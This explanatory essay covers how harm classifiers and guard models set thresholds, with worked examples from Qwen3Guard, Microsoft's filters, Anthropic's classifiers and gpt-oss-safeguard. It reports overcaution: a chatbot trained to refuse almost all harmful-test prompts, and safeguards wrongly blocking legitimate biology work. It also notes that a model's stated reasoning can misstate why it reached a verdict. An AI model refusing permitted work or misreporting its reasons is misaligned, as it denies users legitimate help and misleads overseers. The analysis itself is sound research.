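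The formula weights all missed harms equally, and all wrong blocks equally. But missing a death threat is worse than missing an insult, and blocking a plea for help is worse than blocking a joke. Setting a separate threshold for each category partly solves this problem.

A single threshold also allows only two options, blocking a post or doing nothing. Suppose a missed harm and a wrong block each cost 10, and review by a moderator who is always right costs 2 per post. Sending a post to the moderator then has the lowest expected cost whenever its score is between 0.2 and 0.8. If review costs 4, the range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6, and above 5 it disappears. The staffing budget therefore affects which posts the software handles alone, though the person who sets the budget may never have seen the threshold.

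### A million messages

When harm is rare, percentages can make a threshold look better than it is. In a hypothetical set of a million messages, 1% are harmful, and the classifier has two settings. Setting A catches 95% of the harmful messages and blocks 5% of the harmless ones. Setting B catches 70% of the harmful messages and blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
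| Harmful messages caught | 9,500 | 7,000 |
| Missed harms | 500 | 3,000 |
| Wrong blocks | 49,500 | 4,950 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 16% | 59% |
| F1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

A salesperson could truthfully say that setting A correctly classifies 95% of harmful messages and 95% of acceptable ones, even though about five of every six messages it blocks are acceptable.

Setting A catches 2,500 more harmful messages than setting B but wrongly blocks 44,550 more harmless ones, or about 18 for each extra catch. Anyone who prefers A must think that catching one more harmful message is worth at least that many wrong blocks. Making 18 people rephrase something seems reasonable if it stops an attempt to groom a child, but absurd if it stops a swear word.

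The number of wrong blocks for each extra catch also depends on how common the harm is, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. If 10% of messages were harmful, each extra catch would mean only 1.6 more wrong blocks. At 0.17%, the share of hateful text OpenAI found in its own traffic, it would mean about 106. Public test sets tend to contain a much higher share of harmful text than that. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, and 200 of the 450 in XSTest are unsafe. Someone who chooses a setting based on a test set may therefore accept a trade-off that they would reject on real traffic.

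### The costs inside F1

A team that would rather not argue about how to weigh false positives against false negatives can choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. This choice still implies a relative weight for the two errors, even though it seems neutral.

F1 equals twice the number of harmful posts caught, divided by the number of harmful posts plus the number of flagged posts. Flagging one more post with a calibrated score of p adds 2p to the top of that fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom. The fraction rises only if 2p is larger than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the best F1 the classifier can reach, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Putting that threshold into the cost formula shows what it implies:

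| Best F1 | Threshold | Implied cost of a missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.2 times a wrong block |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 2.3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 9 times |

A team can end up with any of these ratios without anyone choosing it, because the ratios depend on how well the classifier works, not on how much an insult hurts. If a team improved its model's F1 score from 0.4 to 0.6 and tuned the threshold for F1 again, the team would start treating missed harms as less serious, even if no one had changed their mind about how serious they are.

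The threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest achievable F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, that threshold can't exceed 0.5, so someone who believes that wrong blocks are worse than missed harms can't express that view by maximising F1. Other measures have their own built-in preferences. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the F1 result using calculus and shows that, for another measure, the best threshold is half the precision.

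Lipton and colleagues point out that whether a post gets flagged can depend on the other posts in its batch. A post with a 10% chance of being harmful gets flagged if every other post is less likely to be harmful. In a large batch where every other post has a 50% chance, the best possible F1 is about two thirds, so the threshold rises to half of that, about a third, and the same post isn't flagged.

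A classifier that has learned nothing, and gives every post the same score, gets its highest F1 by flagging everything. If 1% of posts are harmful, every post scores 0.01 and flagging them all produces an F1 of about 0.02. The best threshold is half that F1, just under 0.01, so every post is flagged. Lipton and colleagues studied this problem in a system that assigns 26,853 subject labels to biomedical articles. When the system lacked useful clues about a rare label, tuning for the average F1 across labels made it apply that label often. A team that tunes each harm category separately for F1 will set the lowest threshold for the category its classifier detects worst.

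Many teams use F1 only to compare models and set their thresholds some other way. F1 is better than accuracy for comparing models when harm is rare. But a buyer who picks the model with the highest F1 is still accepting the way F1 weights missed harms against wrong blocks. In the million-message example, setting B has a much higher F1 than setting A, but someone who thinks a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a wrong block should choose A.

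Average F1 is also the main figure in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA that includes several of NVIDIA's own models. The average gives three test sets equal weight, so each of XSTest's 450 prompts counts about 11 times as much as one of ToxicChat's 5,083. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that F1 doesn't show where the errors come from, and separately reports the share of unsafe content caught and the share of safe content allowed. It recommends permissive models for social platforms and restrictive ones for clinical tools and child safety.

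Its general advice is to lean towards whichever error is "cheaper for your product". That is natural advice for a business, but it puts the company's losses into the formula instead of those of the people affected by the errors. A wrongly blocked user who leaves may do the company almost no harm, while a missed harm that reaches the newspapers does it great damage. The company's threshold could then be much lower than the one its users would choose, or higher if the people harmed aren't its customers.

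### Strict, loose and "controversial"

Qwen3Guard's customers make part of the decision by choosing between strict mode, which blocks "controversial" content, and loose mode, which allows it. The "controversial" label is meant for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. On prompts from OpenAI's moderation test set, the largest version has an F1 of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode, but on Aegis strict mode does better.

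The headline average of 90.0 mixes results from the two modes. Averaged separately for each mode, the figures in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* come to 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose. Either average would put the model slightly behind PolyGuard, a competitor that has only one mode and averages 87.0.

The Qwen Team suggests that the tests reflect different attitudes to risk. Some test builders let a doubtful prompt through, assuming the chatbot will answer it responsibly ("trust-but-verify"). Others prefer to stop it before the chatbot sees it ("prevent-at-source"). Which approach is better depends partly on how well the chatbot handles such prompts, so a customer who upgrades the chatbot might have reason to loosen the guard model.

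A version with only two labels still has a border between safe and unsafe, but the customer can't move it. When the team trained a mid-sized version without the "controversial" label, the border was a compromise that suited neither OpenAI's test set nor Aegis especially well. That version scored 70.2 on OpenAI's set and 86.1 on Aegis, while the version with the label scored 80.2 and 90.9 in the better mode for each test.

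The team based the "controversial" label on disagreement between models, not between people. It split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Both then labelled the other half, and any example they labelled differently became "controversial". The width of the middle band therefore depends on how lopsided the team made the two mixtures, which it adjusted by checking the models' performance on a validation set. A larger Qwen model later helped to clean up the labels.

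This worked because the proportion of safe examples moves the border between safe and unsafe. The report is inconsistent about the direction, since extra safe examples make a model more permissive in one passage and stricter in the next. The effect itself is clear enough, because the whole method relies on it. Engineers therefore partly set a threshold when they choose the training mix, before there are any scores. A customer who later adjusts the mode can only choose between borders the team has already built in.

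The same team also used Qwen3Guard to train a small chatbot, rewarding it only for replies that the guard model rated safe, so only unsafe replies counted as mistakes. On a test made up mostly of harmful prompts, the chatbot's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The formula predicts something similar for a classifier. If a wrong block carries no penalty, the threshold is zero and blocking everything minimizes the total penalty.

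The team then changed the reward to −10 or lower for an unsafe reply and −5 or lower for a refusal, with a separate model scoring how helpful the other replies were. Refusals fell to 5.3%. According to WildGuard, the share of safe replies barely fell, from 100% to 98.1%. According to a large Qwen model used as a judge, it fell from 99.7% to 86.5%. Companies rarely write down how much worse they consider one kind of mistake than another, as this one did, but the report doesn't explain why the numbers are 10 and 5.

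### Microsoft's three settings

Most customers never see a cost or a probability, only a menu. Microsoft's filters for the models on its Foundry platform grade text in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) as safe, low, medium or high severity. The customer chooses the level at which filtering starts. In June 2026, Microsoft described the settings like this:

| Setting | What it flags | Microsoft's comment |
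|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | "Least restrictive" |
| Medium | Medium and high severity | None |
| High | High severity only | "Most restrictive" |

The comments are reversed, because the low setting flags the most content and so restricts users the most. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a guide to an older version of the platform, correctly calls filtering all three levels the "strictest" configuration. A third page, Microsoft's *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, tells learners to "raise the blocking threshold" to "Highest blocking", although raising a threshold normally means blocking less.

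This is almost certainly a mistake. But a developer building an app for children could choose "High" because Microsoft calls it the most restrictive, and so let through everything except the most severe material. The developer would probably notice only by testing the filter or reading the column about what that setting flags.

The severity definitions show what changes between two neighbouring settings. For hate, the low level includes slurs quoted directly in the media, as well as content that protects identity groups. The post about the shift manager would probably be rated low. The default setting, which filters medium and high severity, would then let it through, while the strictest setting, which also filters low severity, would block it. For self-harm, the low level includes people describing their own experiences and seeking professional help. Microsoft's example is someone who has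 had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide and asks for advice. A school that chose the strictest setting to protect vulnerable pupils would block that message.

The school may have good reasons to block it if the chatbot gives bad advice, and could show a helpline number instead. But the school needs to know it has made this choice, and it can't tell that from the word "low".

The menu also covers only half of the formula, severity, which is roughly how bad a missed harm would be. The customer can't adjust how sure the model must be before it grades something as medium instead of low, so Microsoft makes that decision for everyone.

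Any customer can move between the three levels, but turning the filters partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval. The default is stricter for image generation than for text, with filtering starting at low severity, according to Microsoft's list of default policies. A customer who accepts both defaults therefore accepts two different judgments about how much risk is acceptable.

### Blocking harmless questions on purpose

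Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more than most companies about the harmless queries it wrongly blocks. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with dangerous subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original version increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, while a newer version had a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is a drop from about 3,800 refusals per million harmless queries to 500.

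When Anthropic announced the original system, it said the increase was not statistically significant, so the true figure could have been somewhat higher or lower. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the newer version, still lists the 0.38% rate as one reason the original was hard to deploy. The paper describes the 0.05% as a share of all production traffic, while Anthropic's announcement describes it as a share of harmless queries. If harmful queries are rare, the two figures are almost the same, but somebody had to decide which queries were harmless to calculate the announcement's version.

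Those rates are low partly because the topics are narrow. By contrast, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, in 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says openly that the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's tests had found that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

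Under the formula, if a missed harm is a million times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is about one in a million. No realistic test could show that a classifier's scores are accurate at that level, so it is reasonable to draw a wide border around the whole subject. Anthropic calls the probably harmless content inside the border a "safety margin".

Anthropic also reduced the harm of each wrong block by sending blocked questions to Opus 5, a less capable model, so the user usually still got an answer. That justifies a lower threshold, which produces more wrong blocks. The company adds that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months, which would have denied access to everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

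But wrongly blocking a request can do much more than annoy the user. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users reported harmless requests setting off the safeguards, and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic believes AI could do the most good in biology and medicine. If a block delays work on a treatment, it also harms patients who have never used the model.

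In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an update to its classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Since the company says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, most of the questions blocked earlier must be ones it now considers acceptable. The new version still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

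Some of the improvement may not have required a trade-off. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, but a better classifier can make fewer of both. Anthropic says it both improved the classifier's ability to tell harmless questions from dual-use ones and moved the border. Without figures for missed harms before and after, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. The 85% figure is relative, and the announcement doesn't give the number of wrong blocks that remain.

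Cybersecurity followed a similar pattern. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, released in September, because the model was more capable, and reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. But the blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's own tests, the model scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computing tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, than the same model with lighter safeguards.

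### One threshold for different groups

Wrongly blocking a text harms its writer, while letting a harmful one through harms its readers or the people it targets. Using the same threshold for several groups may also produce far more mistakes for some than for others.

The same threshold change can weaken protection much more in one language than in another. In strict mode, the largest Qwen3Guard does about equally well on toxic prompts in Spanish and Arabic, with F1 scores of 88.9 and 88.4. In loose mode, the scores drop to 77.4 in Spanish and 43.5 in Arabic. Loose mode only removes flags, so the drop must come from harmful prompts it lets through. A company that tested loose mode only in Spanish might accept the loss in return for fewer wrong blocks, and unknowingly give Arabic speakers much weaker protection.

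Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for the four main categories in eight languages, which don't include Arabic. It warns that accuracy and false positives may vary in other languages, and recommends testing. Customers who use the filters in Arabic still see the same three settings as those who use them in one of the eight languages.

Shared thresholds can also treat dialects unequally. Suppose half of the standard English posts that score 0.5 are harmful, but only a quarter of those in African American English are, because the classifier has learned to associate the dialect with toxicity. For people who write standard English, a threshold of 0.5 treats missing a harmful post and blocking a harmless one as equally bad. For people who write in the dialect, it blocks posts that have a 25% chance of being harmful, which makes sense only if missing a harmful post is at least three times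 as bad as blocking a harmless one. The platform therefore applies a harsher policy to them, even though it uses the same threshold for everyone.

Correcting the scores for each dialect would help, but software would first have to guess which dialect each post is written in. The correction would also leave differences like those between communities A and B, whose scores were already calibrated. Setting thresholds to equalise mistaken blocks would mean treating two posts differently because of who wrote them, even when they are equally likely to be harmful. People would disagree about whether that is fair compensation for a bad classifier or discrimination.

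Thresholds that differ by language are less controversial, because software can usually identify the language without guessing anything about the writer. Another option is to ask people who they are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This is sensible if verification makes misuse less likely, because a question from a verified vaccine laboratory is then less risky than the same question from a stranger. But an established laboratory can probably prove its good intentions more easily than a student working alone, who may ask the same question for the same reason and get the more restricted version.

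## Does writing the policy in plain language bring the choices into the open?

Most of the classifiers described so far learned what to flag from labelled examples. Others take a written policy as input each time they check a post, so a platform can change the rule by editing the policy instead of relabelling thousands of texts. If the platform publishes the policy, its users can read it too.

### A policy and a post go in

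One such classifier is gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model that OpenAI released in October 2025 for anyone to download and modify. It comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a developer gives the model a policy and some content, and the model writes out its reasoning and a verdict. A traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer the rule from how texts that people labelled safe differ from those they labelled unsafe.

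A template in LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* has space for key terms, a list of what violates the policy and a list of what doesn't. Two websites could use that layout to treat the post about the shift manager's slur differently:

| | Forum for workers | Homework site for children |
|---|---|---|
| Key term | A slur is a word that people mainly use to demean others for their race, religion, sexuality or disability | The same |
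| Violates the policy | Calling someone a slur, or using one to insult a group | Spelling out a slur, whoever said it first and for whatever reason |
| Does not violate the policy | Repeating a slur to report or criticise its use | Describing an insult without spelling out the slur |
| The workplace post | Stays up | Comes down, but the writer can repost it without the word |

Neither site has to hire annotators or train a model, and anyone who reads both policies can see where they differ.

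### A rule people can argue about

When a trained classifier gives the workplace post a score of 0.6 and the platform deletes it, the writer can only say that the result seems wrong. On the homework site, the writer could object to the rule itself, perhaps by suggesting that the software replace slurs with asterisks.

Communities can also write rules that no general harm taxonomy would include. OpenAI's examples are a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews. In March 2026, OpenAI published six policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that outside organisations, including Common Sense Media, helped decide what the policies should cover, and that developers can adapt them. For example, a school that disagrees with the policy on "harmful body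 ideals and behaviors" can rewrite it.

Written policies also make it much easier to apply Alexandrova's check of whether a result holds when the definition changes. A platform could run the same thousand posts through the model under both slur policies and read the ones that get different verdicts.

### How closely the models follow the policy

All this assumes that the model follows the policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. Accuracy on a single policy could be much higher, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, independently, would get all seven right only 48% of the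 time. But OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so outsiders can't work out the accuracy for each one.

OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a test of Reflection's classifier, which learned its policy during training and doesn't read one when it checks a text. On user requests it had an F1 of 88.8%, compared with 76.5% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model and 74.7% for the larger one, both of which read the policy. Reflection wrote both the policy and the test, which gave its own model an advantage. A general-purpose model from DeepSeek that read the same policy scored 88.5%, so reading a policy doesn't have to reduce accuracy, although DeepSeek's model used about five times as much computing power per item.

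The threshold is harder to adjust when a model reads a policy. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris still caught 78.6% of the harmful ones, but DeepSeek's model caught only 46.6%. The probabilities behind its verdicts were mostly close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold discarded many correct flags. A platform that wants fewer wrong blocks could write "if in doubt, allow it" in the policy, but how much doubt is enough would then depend on the model.

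Exceptions, such as permission to quote a slur, are especially difficult. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested models on 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy. The models had to name every rule that the conversation broke and no others. The researchers, most of whom work at ByteDance, also tried giving gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time, along with whatever context that rule needed:

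| Policy | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Exceptions and conditions added | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Similar rules in invented terms | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

These policies had between 16 and 33 rules on average, and a typical conversation broke about six of them, so a model could miss one rule and still correctly block the conversation. Language models wrote the policies and conversations and supplied the labels, though human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they checked. The low scores matter most if a platform wants to tell people which rule they broke.

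Zhang and colleagues found that even GPT-5.5 could mistake a statement for a chatbot's own view when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it. Models were also too quick to apply an exception when one phrase resembled it, even if the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply. A model could therefore delete the workplace post reporting the manager's slur and keep an attack that begins "I'm only quoting, but".

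### When the policy is vague or silent

Suppose someone on the workers' forum writes, "He called her a [slur] lol." The policy doesn't settle how to treat this post, just as it doesn't settle the case of the comedian who enjoys repeating a slur he disapproves of. If the model keeps classifying such posts the same way, the forum has a new rule that no one wrote into the policy.

How the model reads policies also depends partly on labels that developers can't see. OpenAI based the approach on Safety Reasoner, a model it rewarded during training for matching human experts' judgments. Those experts presumably had to settle doubtful cases too.

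Small changes in wording can affect verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Palla and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 playlist requests from a music platform. They changed only the punctuation of the policy in one version and shortened the phrasing in another. Average accuracy was almost identical, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but the model gave different verdicts on some requests depending on the version.

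To test how models judge content that a policy doesn't cover, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, leaving the others in place, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard model designed to read policies, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned before answering.

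The models mostly answered "safe" when the researchers removed the whole policy, so these results don't seem to come from a general sense of what is harmful. Perhaps a list of other rules prompts a model to look for violations. Either way, a community that deletes its rule against slurs can't assume that the model will stop removing slurs. Li and colleagues were presenting a rival guard model and didn't try this test on gpt-oss-safeguard, which may do better.

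### Posts about a war

The training that makes a chatbot polite and cautious may also affect how it labels other people's words. Rogers and Zhang (2025) studied this in *A bias towards neutrality?*, using posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese social network. In earlier work, GPT-3.5 had labelled most of the posts neutral, and the researchers and subject experts had changed many of those labels to pro-Russian.

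They then gave the posts and the same prompt to four other models: Llama-2, Mistral-7b, Qwen-1.5 and Falcon-7b. A previous study had compared how often these models refused to complete prompts that invited stereotypes, such as "why are older men". Llama refused most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. All four labelled most of the Weibo posts neutral, and the models that refused more often also chose "neutral" more often.

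Rogers and Zhang conclude that stronger safety training leads to more neutral labels, but the evidence is weak. With only four models, the ranking by neutrality would match the ranking by safety training by chance one time in 24, and the differences in their labels were small. Falcon, which often completed the stereotypes, was almost as neutral as Llama. The models may instead have missed what the experts noticed. All four models are also now old.

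The prompt may also have contributed, because it defined neutral posts as giving "factual updates" without assigning blame. One post reported that Hungary refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. The experts called it pro-Russian, presumably because such stories fit into a wider campaign, but "neutral" is a reasonable label under the prompt's definition. A platform with a rule against war propaganda would have to say whether posts like this count as propaganda. Otherwise the model's interpretation becomes the rule, and if several models agree, their interpretation could look like a fact about the posts.

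### An explanation may not be the reason

Developers can read gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning, which is more than most guard models offer. But OpenAI warns in its report that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. OpenAI chose not to train the model to produce a particular kind of reasoning, so that developers can see how it reasons. OpenAI doesn't say in the report how often the reasoning differs from the policy.

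If the model deleted the workplace post from the workers' forum and wrote that the policy bans all slurs, a moderator who knew the policy would notice the mistake. The moderator would be less likely to notice a problem if the model cited the right clause and argued plausibly that the writer was insulting the manager, even though it would have flagged any text containing the slur.

A better check is to change the policy and see whether the verdict changes. If the post is still removed after someone adds "repeating a slur is always allowed" to the policy, the written rule probably didn't decide the case. Moderators could run this test without understanding how the model works, but users who receive only the explanation can't run it.

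### Instructions outside the policy

The policy is usually only part of what the model reads. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk et al., 2026) describes a "prompt stack", in which instructions from a model's developer take priority over those from its customers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to use a similar order of priority, so that companies hosting the model and developers using it can each set limits. A forum that rents access to the model could therefore publish its entire policy without knowing that the host had added a higher-priority instruction.

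The prompt can also contain facts about the person who posted. An example in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. Recent posts could help show that someone is reporting abuse at work. It is less clear why a slur should be more acceptable from an account with more followers. Someone who reads only the policy can't tell whether the follower count affects the model's decision.

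Software around the model adds further choices. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the company's library rejects content if it can't find a verdict in the model's answer. This treats wrongly blocking content as better than missing harmful content, which may suit a children's site but not a crisis line.

Many platforms also keep their policies private. OpenAI says its published policies for teenagers don't reflect the full extent of its internal ones. According to its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, the company often starts with stricter internal policies when it launches a model and then adjusts them. That is a sensible way to handle unfamiliar risks, but someone whose request the system blocked in the first week may be unable to find out which version of the policy applied.

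Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to a prompt and the reason for it. They acknowledge that documenting every small edit would be a burden. But a platform can't safely record only the edits that seem important, because even punctuation can change verdicts. Software could save the exact prompt with each verdict, so people would only have to explain the changes they meant to make.

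### Three hundred lines about harassment

One response to vague policies is to write much longer ones. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, call theirs "constitutions", extending an idea from Anthropic's work, including its Constitutional Classifiers. Each defines one category of harm, with required elements, rules for deciding, notes on borderline cases and worked examples. The one on harassment is over 300 lines long. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells security products for AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in labels that customers consider reliable.

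The documents separate intent from content. If a user asks a chatbot to write a defamatory message about a coworker and it refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. The reverse is true if a user asks for a summary of a forum thread and the summary repeats abuse. For the workplace post, a platform could record that the writer meant no harm and still decide separately whether the word should appear, a distinction that a single "harassment" label would hide.

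Berlin and Swanda compared labels from several language models on real conversations with ChatGPT, first using one-paragraph definitions and then the constitutions. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with the one-paragraph definition and 0.4 with the constitution. Disagreements between the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and Opus about harassing content also fell, from 29.3 to 1.9 per 1,000.

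The improvement is large, but part of it may come from narrower definitions. For example, the constitutions exclude hostility towards the chatbot and fiction without a real target. If fewer conversations count as harassment, models have fewer opportunities to disagree about which ones do. The harassment results also rest on a small number of positive cases, as few as 16 under the constitution.

On another set of conversations, three models reading the constitutions agreed with each other more often than three people did:

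| Category | Cases without unanimity per 1,000, people | Cases without unanimity per 1,000, models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The gap in consistency between the models and the annotators was widest for non-violent crime, where much of the difficulty is deciding which offences belong in the category. Annotators often chose only a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, when they could have chosen both. Detailed instructions are a good way to reduce that kind of confusion. The models were only slightly more consistent than the annotators on harassment, where people are more likely to disagree about what is acceptable.

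Berlin and Swanda argue that when two models disagree, the definition is incomplete and the remedy is "tighter specification". But tighter wording can also settle a question about values by fiat. Before writing the harassment constitution, the team had a public description, a workbook for annotators and a classification prompt, which contradicted one another on questions such as whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The team debated the contradictions and wrote down a ruling. The models might have agreed just as well if the team had chosen the ruling by tossing a coin.

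People outside the company can't object to the ruling, because Cisco hasn't released the constitutions. Cisco says their descriptions of harmful behaviour and example attacks could be misused. That is a good reason to withhold the attacks, but a weaker one for withholding a ruling about criticism of politicians.

Length can also make a policy less open. Berlin and Swanda argue for using models because people can't keep so much detail in mind while labelling. The people whose messages the system checks would have the same trouble. They could look up one clause but would struggle to tell how it interacts with the others. Language models also help write the constitutions by turning a person's general direction into detailed wording and suggesting changes. A person has to approve each change, but Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that some suggestions mislead the reviewers.

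Even this much detail didn't settle the question raised by the workplace post. Three leading models still disagreed 191 times under the constitutions. In more than 20 of these disagreements, rules about the presence of slurs conflicted with exclusions for educational use. In most of the disputed cases the researchers checked, each model cited a real provision, but not the same one. The constitutions also set how cautious models should be, with settings such as "HIGH" and "MODERATE", but models applied the same setting differently. A person could settle these cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

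### Who applies the rule

Neumann and colleagues argue that a prompt can't provide everything people need from moderation. Moderators discuss difficult cases, hear appeals and notice when a community starts to use a word differently. Volunteers who hand routine decisions to a model may lose the knowledge they need to write good rules. They may also start writing rules that suit the model, a danger Palla and colleagues raise too. A community might replace "don't be cruel to newcomers" with a list of banned insults because the model applies the list more consistently, even though members can be cruel without using any of them.

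These are arguments about possible problems, without measurements of actual ones. They are also stronger for a volunteer-run forum than for a large platform, where a contractor may already apply a private policy without consulting users. Replacing that contractor with a model that applies a public policy could give users more influence, provided they can appeal to a person with the authority to change the rule.

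Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions, because the models can't take responsibility for decisions of their own. That seems too strict for millions of obvious spam messages, since a person can take responsibility for the system without reading every message. On the workers' forum, volunteers could let the model handle clear cases and meet weekly to discuss a sample of posts that quote slurs. They would then have a chance to notice that "lol" posts were staying up and to decide whether to allow them.

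## How far do classifiers disagree about the same content?

A platform can change which posts it removes by switching classifiers, even if its rules stay the same. When researchers test several classifiers on the same texts, they often find a lot of disagreement. The classifiers may disagree because they apply different values, because one is worse at the job, or by chance.

### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

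Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. They built about 1.3 million English sentences from templates. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and one of 55 hostile phrases, usually followed by a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, with only the group's name changed, so any difference in a system's scores between groups came from the name.

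On the hateful sentences, Mistral's moderation service averaged a score of 0.943 and Perspective 0.514. Mistral Large averaged 0.797, GPT-4o 0.569, and the other three between 0.58 and 0.71.

These averages don't show how many posts each system would remove. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the systems' flags that Mistral flags text scoring above about 0.63 and OpenAI flags text scoring above about 0.40. The different thresholds offset some of the gap between their scores. Perspective scores toxicity, which the researchers treated as hate, but doesn't flag text.

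The systems agreed more about some kinds of target than others:

| Target of the hateful sentences | Average score | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Gender | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Race | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Class | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Education | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Interests, such as animal rights | 0.50 | 0.31 |

This pattern is partly arithmetic, since scores can't go above 1 and a high average leaves less room for spread. Differing definitions of hate probably explain some of the rest. Policies commonly protect people from attacks on their race, but fewer protect them from attacks on their schooling or hobbies. The researchers gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, to see what the models would count as hate by default. Attacks on "woke people" averaged 0.943 on Mistral's service and 0.417 on OpenAI's, and either figure could be right,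 depending on the definition of hate.

The systems disagreed even more about positive sentences that contained slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people." For slurs against Black people, Claude's scores were between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142, far below its apparent threshold. Someone who thinks a slur hurts readers whatever the sentence says would agree with Claude. A similar question arises with the post about the shift manager's slur, although its writer was quoting the word rather than using it.

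Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective averaged around 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise for white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03 or less. A platform could reasonably want to remove praise for the Klan, and Mistral's scores could come from a rule against praising extremists. They could also come from a reaction to particular words. Perspective's average of 0.596 for positive sentences about "stupid people" looks more like a reaction to the word "stupid".

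Fasching and Lelkes conclude that the systems differ fundamentally in how they conceptualise unacceptable speech. Their experiment can't establish this because it doesn't test other explanations for the differences. The test sentences also lack the sarcasm, coded language and context of real posts, and because they are built from a few dozen phrases, a million of them are much less varied than a million posts. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs. The companies have since released newer general-purpose models, so the figures are a poor guide to which system is strictest today.

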